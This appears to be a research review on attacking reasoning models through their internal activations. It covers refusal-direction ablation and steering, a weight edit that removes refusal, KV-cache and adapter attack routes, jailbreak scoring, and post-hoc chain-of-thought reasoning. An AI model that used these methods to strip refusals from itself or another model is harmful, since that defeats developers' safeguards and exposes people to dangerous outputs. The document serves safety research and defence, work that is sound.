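# Adversarial manipulation of reasoning models through their internal representations

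## Activations, reasoning traces and who can change them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write an extended chain of thought (CoT) before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. The CoT is ordinary text. The model computes both the CoT and the answer from activations, the vectors of numbers it produces at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can read the activations and overwrite them while the model is running. Adversarial manipulation through internal representations means changing activations, directly or through a crafted input, to get behaviour that the model's developers tried to prevent. Most often that behaviour is answering a harmful request that the model would normally refuse.

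Researchers manipulate models' internal representations partly to find out how vulnerable the models are, especially open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They also do it to test whether a particular vector helps produce an answer. If changing the vector changes the answer, the vector had some part in producing it. Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models, often with about 8 billion parameters, and some of the groundwork comes from chat models that write no chain of thought.

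### From tokens to activations and back

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, starts by looking up a vector for each token of its input. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, then

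$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. No layer replaces the total. Whatever one layer has added stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it, which is why a vector that an attacker slips in halfway up the stack can still affect the output at the top. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

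Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At position $i$, a head matches a "query" vector against a "key" vector for every position up to and including $i$, and the matches give a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The head then mixes "value" vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights and writes the result to the current position:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

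An attention head copies selected parts of earlier activations forward. A change to the activation at one position can reach every later position this way, but only in layers above the one where the change was made.

The model picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input, and starts again from the bottom layer with the longer sequence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading models' reasoning for safety purposes, identifies the CoT as the only way for information to pass from later layers to earlier ones. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the written text at some point.

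Suppose someone alters the activations while a reasoning model is writing the first sentence of its CoT. The change shifts the next-word probabilities, and the model writes a different word. The model then processes that word as input, which affects the activations at every layer, including those below the point of interference. Those activations produce the next word, and the process repeats. The interference may stop before the answer begins, but the sentences it caused remain in the context.

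Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into which DeepSeek distilled the reasoning of its much larger R1. They took 100 harmful requests, all of which the model refused, and had it write new CoTs while they pushed its activations towards compliance. Then they switched the interference off and gave the model those CoTs to answer from. It complied with 48 of the 100 requests, against 94 with the interference left on. In this one model, then, the text on its own preserved about half of the effect. (A chat model also reads back its own output as it writes. The difference is that a reasoning model has a long stretch of text in which a change can build up before the answer starts.)

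### Directions, and two ways to move along them

Pushing activations "towards compliance" requires a direction, meaning a vector in activation space along which the property varies. The usual recipe is the difference in means. The experimenter collects activations from one layer for two sets of examples, say requests that the model refused and requests that it answered, averages each set, and subtracts:

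$$r = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The vector $\hat{r}$ has length 1 and keeps only the orientation. Activation steering adds a multiple of it while the model runs, and directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$\text{steering: } x' = x + \alpha \hat{r} \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (\hat{r}^{\top} x)\,\hat{r}$$

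A negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of refusal and multiple-choice questions, uses the unit vector in both formulas. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, steer with the raw difference $r$, so the same $\alpha$ can produce pushes of quite different sizes in the two papers.

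As a two-dimensional example, suppose activations average (2.2, 2.6) for refused requests and (1.0, 1.0) for answered ones. The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new activation, (2, 1), has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 along this direction. Ablation subtracts 2.0 units of the direction, and steering with $\alpha$ = 1.5 adds 1.5 units.

| | Activation | Component along (0.6, 0.8) |
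| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of refused requests | (2.2, 2.6) | 3.4 |
| Mean of answered requests | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.4 |
| New activation | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| After ablation | (0.8, -0.6) | 0 |
| After adding 1.5 units | (2.9, 2.2) | 3.5 |

Steering moved the activation to about where refused requests normally lie. Ablation moved it to zero, well below the 1.4 typical of answered requests. An ablated model can therefore be working with activations unlike any it would produce by itself, and this may cause some of its behavior. Both operations leave the activation unchanged in every dimension at right angles to the direction, and a real model has thousands of these.

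Ablating at a single layer would achieve little, because the next layer can write the component back. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore apply the operation at every layer and token position. They also describe a weight edit with the same effect, which replaces each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$, so that the model can no longer write along $\hat{r}$. The edited model runs on ordinary software, and nobody has to intervene on its activations.

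A difference in means picks up everything that differs between the two sets, including differences the researchers didn't intend to capture. Yang and colleagues subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful requests that the model refused, so their direction mixes whether a request is harmful with whether the model will refuse it. Yamaguchi and colleagues compare harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, though a second version of their dataset adds some harmless requests. The two directions may therefore represent different things, even though they are computed with the same formula.

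### The refusal direction in chat models

Andy Arditi and colleagues established the method in this field with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They examined 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each that controls refusal. Ablating this direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. The second result is evidence that ablation did not work just by damaging the models, since general damage would not explain why adding the same direction produces refusals.

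Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, according to the literature summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and reported that a model may still register a request as harmful when a jailbreak (an attack that gets past a model's refusals) has suppressed the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each category has its own direction, yet steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests more often and refusing harmless ones more often. Ablation leaves some refusal components in place.

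One vector is still enough to switch off much of a chat model's refusal behavior, but the claim that this vector is the whole mechanism is now weaker. The results from the 13 chat models also don't settle anything about reasoning models. In a chat model, the refusal signal is in the last tokens before the answer, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues found their "caution" direction within a reasoning model's chain of thought (CoT).

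### Probes

The midpoint between the two group means in the table above is 2.4, so a crude detector could predict a refusal whenever the component along the direction exceeds 2.4. A probe is a more careful detector. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from activations. They report its accuracy or its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

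A probe's good score means that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of material left over from earlier processing, which a probe can read even though no later computation uses it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model, to judge factual statements wrongly on purpose, and applied a published truth probe to its activations during the task. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many separate features, they identified the features the probe depends on and those the model's True/False output is sensitive to. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Deleting these shared features changed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared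 with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. However, the 27% comes from deleting a larger set of features, and the difference was smaller in robustness checks. On statements that weren't used to rank the features, the rates were 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The features the probe depends on therefore do affect behaviour a little, but a probe's weights are a poor guide to which of them matter.

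Activations can also affect an output that probes can barely decode from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. Swapping in activations from a different image at certain middle-layer positions changed the model's count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those positions. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the positions that show the objects, but swapping activations there did not change it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant, and a successful intervention does not reveal what information the component was carrying.

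### Levels of access

The risk outside a laboratory depends on who can reach the activations. Most published experiments assume full white-box access. In *Amnesia* (Raza, Matyunin and colleagues, 2026), this means the attacker has the model's parameters and can observe and change its intermediate activations as it runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, but they could also retrain the model. *Amnesia* cites work by Qi and colleagues in which modest fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training. Editing activations therefore gives this attacker an easier way to do something that was already possible.

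An attacker without that access may be able to supply a component that the operator then loads, such as a complete set of weights, an adapter (a small file of add-on weights) or a shared steering vector. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) class adapters and model checkpoints as supply-chain risks. They stress that good performance on normal tasks is weak evidence that a component is safe, because a capable attacker will preserve that performance. The weight edit described above suits this route because it produces an ordinary model file.

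A server also stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation for each new token. The keys determine how much an attention head draws on each earlier position, and the values are what it copies. Someone with write access to the cache could change what every later token receives from the conversation so far without changing the visible text. They would need access to the serving system, but not control over the weights.

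Ordinary users of a commercial model can only send prompts, but preparing a prompt-based attack may require more access than delivering it. Yamaguchi and colleagues also search for adversarial prompts using the model's gradients (the derivatives that show how a change to the input would change the result), which requires the weights. Anyone can then paste the finished prompt into a chat window, although it may not work on a different model.

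Liu and colleagues count an attack as aimed at internal representations only when it directly edits or optimises the representation itself. They treat a faulty CoT that merely follows from a malicious prompt as a downstream effect. Every prompt changes activations, so if a change were enough, every jailbreak would qualify, and they worry that the category would become an unfalsifiable catch-all. Adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker appends to a request, are harder to classify. Arditi and colleagues found that one suppressed the refusal direction, but this was incidental to an attack aimed at the model's output. Yamaguchi and colleagues' prompt search does target an internal representation, because low "caution" is part of what it optimises. The result still reaches the model as text, so the kind of access does not settle whether an attack belongs in the category.

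### Measuring whether an attack worked

The simplest measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It gives full credit to an answer that is useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack on GPT-4 with a claimed success rate of 43%, and found that the outputs were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They designed the StrongREJECT score to deal with this. A second language model acts as judge. It decides whether the response was a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it was. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

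$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

If a response does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for being convincing, those ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.5, and its score is their average, 0.625. Refusals and responses that comply but make no sense both score 0.

Attacked models often comply with a request but give a useless answer, and one reason is that the attack itself can make answers worse. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreak prompts on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin had no refusals to overcome, so any drop in its scores had to come from worse answers. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most, and they also tended to lower GPT-4o's results on harmless exam questions. These were prompt attacks, but an intervention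 on activations could plausibly do similar damage, which is a good reason to prefer a score that accounts for answer quality.

Automatic judges make mistakes, and the simplest ones are badly biased. Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Searching for stock refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by only 0.01 on average. Its errors on individual responses are larger, about 0.2 for those that human raters thought at least partly harmful, so its averages are more reliable than its individual scores. The test covered prompt-based jailbreaks of non-reasoning models, so it does not directly measure how well the judge handles text from a steered model.

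Yang and colleagues ran a smaller check on a reasoning model, using 50 responses they labelled by hand. Phrase matching identified every compliant response but only 36% of the refusals, for an overall accuracy of 68%. At that rate, a model that refused everything would appear to comply 64% of the time. A classifier built for safety judgements was 86% accurate overall and identified 84% of the refusals, so the same model would still appear to comply 16% of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues score only the final answer, so a response would count as a refusal even if the CoT worked out the harmful details before the model declined.

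Models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Souly and colleagues estimate that an average score over the 313 StrongREJECT prompts has a sampling error of up to 0.05 either way, with 90% confidence. The same formula gives an error of up to 0.08 for 100 prompts, a common number in the experiments on reasoning models.

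Selecting prompts by their scores can distort results more than using small samples does. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested on 116 prompts chosen because the unmodified model's response to each had scored below 0.03. When they drew five new responses per prompt from the same unmodified model, the average score was 0.14. Some of the original refusals had been luck, so 0.14 is the fair baseline for that set, and measuring from zero credits the intervention with a gain that resampling alone would produce. Yang and colleagues avoid the randomness by always taking the most probable token. This makes their compliance rates repeatable, but each rate reflects only one possible response per prompt, and an attacker can keep sampling until a better one appears.

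## Intervention experiments on refusal during reasoning

Two groups, Yamaguchi and colleagues (July 2025) and Yang and colleagues (May 2026), have changed the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to find out what makes a reasoning model refuse. Both got the model to answer most of the harmful requests it had refused. Their results differ for directions taken from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any CoT. Yamaguchi and colleagues had no success with such a direction, whereas Yang and colleagues reached 94% compliance with one.

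### The caution direction

Yamaguchi and colleagues started from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The model refuses some of these and answers others, so they had examples of both outcomes without needing an attack. They kept only the 81 examples whose responses had StrongREJECT scores below 0.10 or above 0.85. The CoTs that led to refusals contained more worried language, so the researchers called those examples "cautious" and the others "incautious".

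They then looked for where the activations of the two groups differ. For each example, they averaged the residual stream over the first 150 tokens of the CoT and, separately, over the last three tokens of the chat template, the fixed text between the user's message and the model's response. A logistic regression classifier predicted the outcome more accurately from the CoT average than from the template average. In plots of the activations, the groups separated within the CoT, most clearly in the middle layers, but overlapped at the end of the prompt. However, the test set had only about 20 examples, a quarter of the total.

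The caution direction is the difference in means between cautious and incautious CoT activations, at the layer where the two groups separated best. The token activations most similar to this direction came from passages in which the model wrote about legal and ethical problems.

Ablating the caution direction raised the mean StrongREJECT score on 116 test requests from 0.00 to 0.78. Ablating it only on the CoT tokens still raised the score to 0.69. On requests that the model had answered, adding the direction lowered the mean score from 0.93 to 0.24, or to 0.34 when it was added only on the CoT tokens. The size of the effect depends on the examples used to compute the direction. Ablation gave a score of 0.71 with the original 81 examples and 0.78 with a larger set that included some harmless requests. The score rose to 0.86 when the CoT activations were also computed without the prompt in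 view.

The starting value of 0.00 results from how the researchers selected the test requests. Measured from the resampled average of 0.14, the gain from ablation is about 0.64. Selection also affected the 0.93, but in the opposite direction, because those requests came from the incautious group, which the researchers had chosen for high scores on one run. They report no resampled average for that group. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than 0.69, although selection could explain most of it only if the responses were very unstable.

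The CoT-only result shows that changing the activations during reasoning is enough to change the answer, but not that the written words carry the effect. Even after the intervention stops, the model's attention heads still use keys and values computed from the ablated CoT activations as it writes the answer. Isolating the effect of the text requires giving it to an unmodified model, which recomputes the keys and values from it. Yang and colleagues also ran this test.

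### Fixed, removed and regenerated reasoning

Yang and colleagues computed their main direction from activations at the last token before the response begins, using 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones. They computed another direction at the marker that closes the CoT. To push the model towards compliance, they steered against the direction at every token position, one layer at a time, and reported the highest rates across layers. The 100 test requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

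They varied the CoT and the steering separately:

| CoT the model answers from | Steering during the answer | Compliance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, written without steering | Off | 0% |
| Original, written without steering | On | 39% |
| None | Off | Not reported |
| None | On | 70% |
| Regenerated under steering | On | 94% |
| Regenerated under steering | Off | 48% |

In the fixed condition, the model wrote a CoT and refused as usual. When the researchers gave it the same CoT again and steered it while it wrote a new answer, it complied with 39 of the 100 requests. With the direction from the end of the CoT, it complied with 43, a difference within sampling error. In the removed condition, the model answered under steering without writing a CoT. The last two rows show the swap described earlier, in which the model answered from steered CoTs with the steering left on or switched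 off.

Steering alone and a new CoT alone each produced roughly half the effect, and together they overcame nearly every refusal. Refusal therefore depends on what the CoT says, since compliance reached only 39% when the steered model kept its original CoT, and also on the activations that steering changes, since the regenerated CoTs worked less well without steering. Yang and colleagues conclude that the text and the activations jointly encode the model's refusal, which they call a dual-signal mechanism.

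"Jointly" is easier to defend than "dual" because a single signal with two influences on it could produce the pattern in the table. The text can affect the answer only through the activations that the model computes when it reads it. The model might refuse whenever one internal quantity is above some threshold, with a refusing CoT raising that quantity and steering lowering it. Steering would then be enough for some requests, a new CoT would be enough for others, and the combination would work for nearly all of them. Steering harder with the original CoT in place would help to show whether there is one signal or two. If there is one, a strong enough push should overcome the CoT, provided that the model still writes coherent answers.

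The original "refusing" CoTs also vary. In some of the published examples, the model works out how to carry out the request in its CoT and then declines in the answer. Steering then has to change less, because the CoT already contains the harmful content. Yang and colleagues noticed that ordinary CoTs stress ethical reasons and steered ones omit them, but they did not check this across the whole sample or test whether removing the ethical sentences increased compliance.

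Their swap experiment also helps interpret the CoT-only result from Yamaguchi and colleagues, where CoT-only ablation kept most of the full effect (0.69 against 0.78). In the swap experiment, the steered text by itself kept only about half (48% against 94%). The altered keys and values left over from the CoT could explain some of this difference, but the two experiments also used different directions and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

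### The clash over the end-of-prompt direction

When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated a direction taken from the end of the prompt, the mean score was 0.06, below the resampled baseline of 0.14, so there is no sign that the ablation would help an attacker. In the matching condition in the other paper, the model wrote a new CoT under steering, and compliance was 94%.

The difference in metrics does not fully explain the gap between a 94% compliance rate and a StrongREJECT score of 0.06. The compliance rates that Yang and colleagues report may be somewhat inflated, but nearly all of the compliant answers would have to be useless to produce a score that low, and the published answers are not useless.

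The contrast sets are a better candidate. Yamaguchi and colleagues labelled each harmful request as refused or answered from a single response. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same on every run. If the model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it, those activations cannot encode the outcome of a particular run, so the label is partly random. CoT activations don't have this problem, because each CoT is paired with its own outcome. Yang and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless requests, a large difference that doesn't depend on random sampling.

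Yamaguchi and colleagues tested part of this explanation in May 2026, when they rewrote and extended their 2025 paper as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* They sampled up to 25 responses per request and computed the end-of-prompt direction only from requests that the model refused or answered at least 80% of the time. They also chose a layer separately for each kind of direction, whereas the original paper used the layer that worked best for the CoT. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ablating the new end-of-prompt direction gave a score of 0.29, compared with 0.89 for the new CoT direction. The test requests were different, so the 0.29 is not strictly comparable with the original 0.06. Cleaner labels and a better layer probably explain some of the original failure, but a large gap between the two directions remains.

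The interventions differ too. Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated their end-of-prompt direction, whereas Yang and colleagues used steering, whose strength they could adjust freely. Yet ablation does work in at least one reasoning model, Qwen3-14B. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a 91% attack success rate on that model after ablating a harmful-versus-harmless direction taken near the end of the prompt. The missing experiment is the same ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. If it succeeded, the contrast set would be the main cause of the conflicting results, and if it failed, ablation itself would be the suspected cause.

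The two papers' findings on the role of the CoT are more consistent than their end-of-prompt results make them appear. Yang and colleagues extracted their steering direction from the end of the prompt but applied it at every token position, including throughout the CoT. The success of this steering therefore doesn't show that refusal is already determined at the end of the prompt. Their steering worked far better when it could also change the CoT, as Yamaguchi and colleagues would have predicted.

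### Other reasoning models and side effects

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* is also the main replication. It covers three more models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The scores below are for 24 requests that all four models consistently refuse. The refusal rates are for a full test set of 487 requests, where a request counts as refused if its responses average below 0.4.

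| Model | Score, CoT direction ablated | Score, end-of-prompt direction ablated | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after (CoT / end-of-prompt) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.89 | 0.29 | 38.7% | 0.4% / 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 29.8% | 3.9% / 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 60.0% | 7.5% / 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 93.4% | 3.5% / 7.0% |

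Ablation sharply reduced refusals in all four models, but the advantage of the CoT direction did not replicate. In the other three models, the end-of-prompt direction scored slightly higher, though with only 24 requests the margins could easily be noise. The failure seems to be peculiar to the one model Yamaguchi and colleagues had tested, although they first took it as evidence about reasoning models in general. The two directions mostly have low cosine similarity, meaning they point in quite different ways, so more than one direction can affect refusal in the same model.

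The researchers counted unfinished responses as zeros in the GPT-OSS-20B figure. With the end-of-prompt direction ablated, 40% of the model's responses to the 24 requests never finished, compared with 2% normally, and some CoTs looped or turned into gibberish. Nearly all the responses that did finish scored close to 1.

The 2025 paper checked for side effects only by reading outputs. For the rewrite, the researchers tested the ablated models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and hard reasoning puzzles. Scores typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms, with two exceptions among the twelve model-benchmark pairs. Arditi and colleagues had found almost no such loss in chat models. Ablation may also have made the models reason worse about whether to refuse, so general damage could explain part of the extra compliance. The original addition experiment is some evidence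 against this for the Llama model, since adding the caution direction increased refusals. Another weakness of the rewrite is that, to save money, the researchers used GPT-OSS-20B as the StrongREJECT judge, even for its own responses. On 200 responses, its scores were distributed much like those of the usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, but that comparison does not test how accurate either judge is on ablated models.

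Evidence from larger models is thin. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, describes steering experiments on GPT-OSS-120B with three separable directions, which track harmfulness before the model deliberates, refusal, and whether the prompt and the CoT fit together. The refusal direction separated examples best, but steering along it worked poorly because it sent the model into endless deliberation. Steering along the third direction while supplying a harmless-looking CoT worked on requests where neither was enough alone. Yang and colleagues similarly found that intervening on activations and text together was most effective in a model about one-fifteenth the size.

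*breaking gpt oss a brief investigation*, an informal LessWrong post, tried a refusal direction from each of a gpt-oss model's 24 layers, but the model refused every time. The post suggests that this might be "just a skill issue", which is plausible given the later results on GPT-OSS-20B. Another forum post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, argues that one direction is not enough for larger models and that several dimensions have to be considered together.

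### Where refusal is decided

Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) concluded that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B makes its refusal decision within the CoT, but their probe results only weakly support this. By the 150th token, the model has often written something cautious, and a probe on those activations can detect the caution already present in the text. Better probe accuracy in the CoT shows that information about the outcome accumulates, which would also happen if the model were writing out a decision it had already made.

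*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* has stronger evidence. For each of 2,446 requests, the researchers generated five CoTs and five answers from each CoT. They then compared the variation in StrongREJECT scores across all answers to a request with the variation across answers that shared a CoT. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation was 0.21 across all answers and 0.11 with the CoT fixed. The answer therefore depended partly on which CoT the model wrote, so it was not already settled at the end of the prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 0.045 and 0.003. The CoT accounts for nearly all of that variation, but there was very little of it, because the model treats most requests the same way every time.

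For some requests, whether the distilled Llama model complied depended on the first sentence of its CoT. The researchers took different opening sentences that the model had written for the same request and had the model continue from each one 15 times. For one request about identity theft, the mean scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.98, although the sentences had similar meanings. In the published examples, openings that described someone else as asking mostly led to refusals, while openings that took up the task in the first person more often led to compliance. Openings from the Llama model had similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This may be because both models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but the researchers did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

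Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that whether the model refuses is decided earlier. They trained probes on the activation at the first token of the CoT in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, and these predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. A classifier given only the word at that position did little better than chance for most of the models, so the information was in the activation rather than the word. For probes trained on the prompt itself, the signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

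They also cut CoTs short at various points and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the CoT, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. For a single prefix, 0.2 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. Later reasoning rarely changed the result, even when the text appeared to weigh both sides. About 74% of the apparent changes of mind came when the sampled answers were already almost all refusals or almost all compliance.

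Much of this fits with the opening-sentence result, since the first sentence falls well within the first 20% of a typical CoT. The remaining disagreement is largely about which requests to study. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, including benign ones, and most of these have an obvious outcome. The opening-sentence experiments used requests on which different CoTs had led to different answers. A probe can be accurate across the whole collection and still fail to predict the outcome of a request that the model refuses half the time. The two accounts still disagree on GPT-OSS-20B. The rewritten paper describes refusal in that model as developing gradually over the CoT, but its published analysis is based on three high-variance requests.

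In experiments by Yang and colleagues, steering succeeded 70% of the time without a CoT and 39% of the time with an ordinary refusing CoT. A CoT that seldom changes the decision can still protect it under attack, because the reasons for refusing appear in the model's context just before its answer. The two results above do not measure the CoT's effect under attack.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, report a result that fits less easily with a caution direction. They built a refused-versus-answered direction for Qwen3-4B and compared activations along it with thinking on and off. The two outcomes overlapped in the CoT when thinking was on, but separated in the empty space where the CoT would have been when it was off. Averaging over a whole CoT may blur a signal that comes and goes, but the rewritten paper also averaged over all CoT tokens and still found a usable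 direction in Qwen3-8B. The signal may also weaken late in the CoT, since *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025) describes a sharp drop at the end of reasoning.

### Removing the chain of thought as a defence

Yang and colleagues suggest that a system could detect a refusal signal in the activations and then suppress the CoT, so that an attacker could not use it to build up compliance. Their results give this mixed support. Compliance was 70% with the CoT suppressed, compared with 94% with a CoT written under steering and 39% with a CoT written before steering began. An attacker who controls the activations from the start would also steer the CoT, so suppressing it would help somewhat, but the model would still answer 70 of 100 requests that it normally refuses. Keeping a CoT written without steering worked better in this experiment, and a separate, unmodified copy of the model could perhaps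 supply one.

They did not measure compliance with no CoT and no steering, so nobody can say how much of the 70% is due to steering. Every test request was one that the model refused after writing a CoT, and it might answer some of them without one even if left alone. Work on other models gives a rough idea of what suppression does when there is no attack on the activations. *SafeChain* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 models gave their safest responses when forced to skip the CoT. Yan and colleagues (a different group from Yang and colleagues) found the same for four Qwen3 models, and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) for three:

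| Model | Harmful answers with / without CoT, Yan and colleagues | Harmful answers with / without CoT, *When Models Outthink Their Safety* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% / 15.4% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% / 9.8% | 41.4% / 35.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 35.6% / 32.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% / 7.6% | 41.5% / 30.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% / 7.4% | – |

The two columns use different requests and judges, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. These all favour suppressing the CoT, but other tests do not. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models less safe and the mid-sized ones safer. Ri and colleagues found that 70–97% of prompts had the same majority outcome with thinking on or off. Where the outcome changed, thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to comply with both harmful and benign requests, and GPT-OSS-20B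 more likely to refuse both. Suppressing the CoT would therefore make GPT-OSS-20B more likely to answer harmful requests even without an attacker.

Suppressing the CoT can also take away the reasoning ability that people use these models for. In tests by Yan and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 43% to 15% for Qwen3-8B and from 43% to 12% for Qwen3-32B, although Qwen3-30B-A3B lost almost nothing. Yang and colleagues propose limiting this loss by suppressing the CoT only after detecting a refusal signal. But their attack pushes activations away from refusal, so a detector that reads the same direction above the steered layer could miss the requests it is meant to catch. A detector in a lower layer would read the activations before the attack changes them. They tested neither placement, and an attacker with full white-box access could switch the detector off.

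## Intervention experiments on answers and decisions

A model settles other things besides whether to refuse while it writes a CoT. Researchers have also steered its answers to yes-or-no questions and its choice of whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. Because these outcomes can be right or wrong, a reader can check whether the CoT gives true reasons for the steered outcome. Researchers ran these experiments out of concern about post-hoc reasoning, in which the model has its answer before the CoT begins and the CoT only justifies it.

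### Reading the outcome before the chain of thought

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested two Gemma 2 and three Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These are chat models prompted to reason, not reasoning models. The prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The questions asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from clues about the order of objects, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

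The researchers took the activation at the final colon of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They computed the difference between the mean activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and the mean for those it went on to answer "no". Similarity to this direction predicted the answers to new questions with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They shuffled which of the options A and B meant "yes", so the method could not succeed by predicting a letter.

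Replacing the CoT with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations, which also suggests that the models often didn't need the CoT. But the early answer is easy to overturn. When the researchers supplied a CoT edited to imply the opposite answer, the models switched answers on 52–78% of the anachronism questions, even though the CoT adds very little accuracy on that task.

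Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran similar probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each request came from one of two benchmarks, When2Call or BFCL, and included a list of tools. The model had to decide whether to call one. A linear probe on the activation just before the first CoT token predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Its predictions agreed with those of a probe at the end of the CoT more than 80% of the time.

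The probe's accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the CoT and then recovered to nearly 1. The models may have become less certain at that point, but the dip could also come from the probe, which reads one token at a time. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that single-token probes performed close to chance when predicting the final answers of larger reasoning models, while probes that pooled activations across many tokens succeeded.

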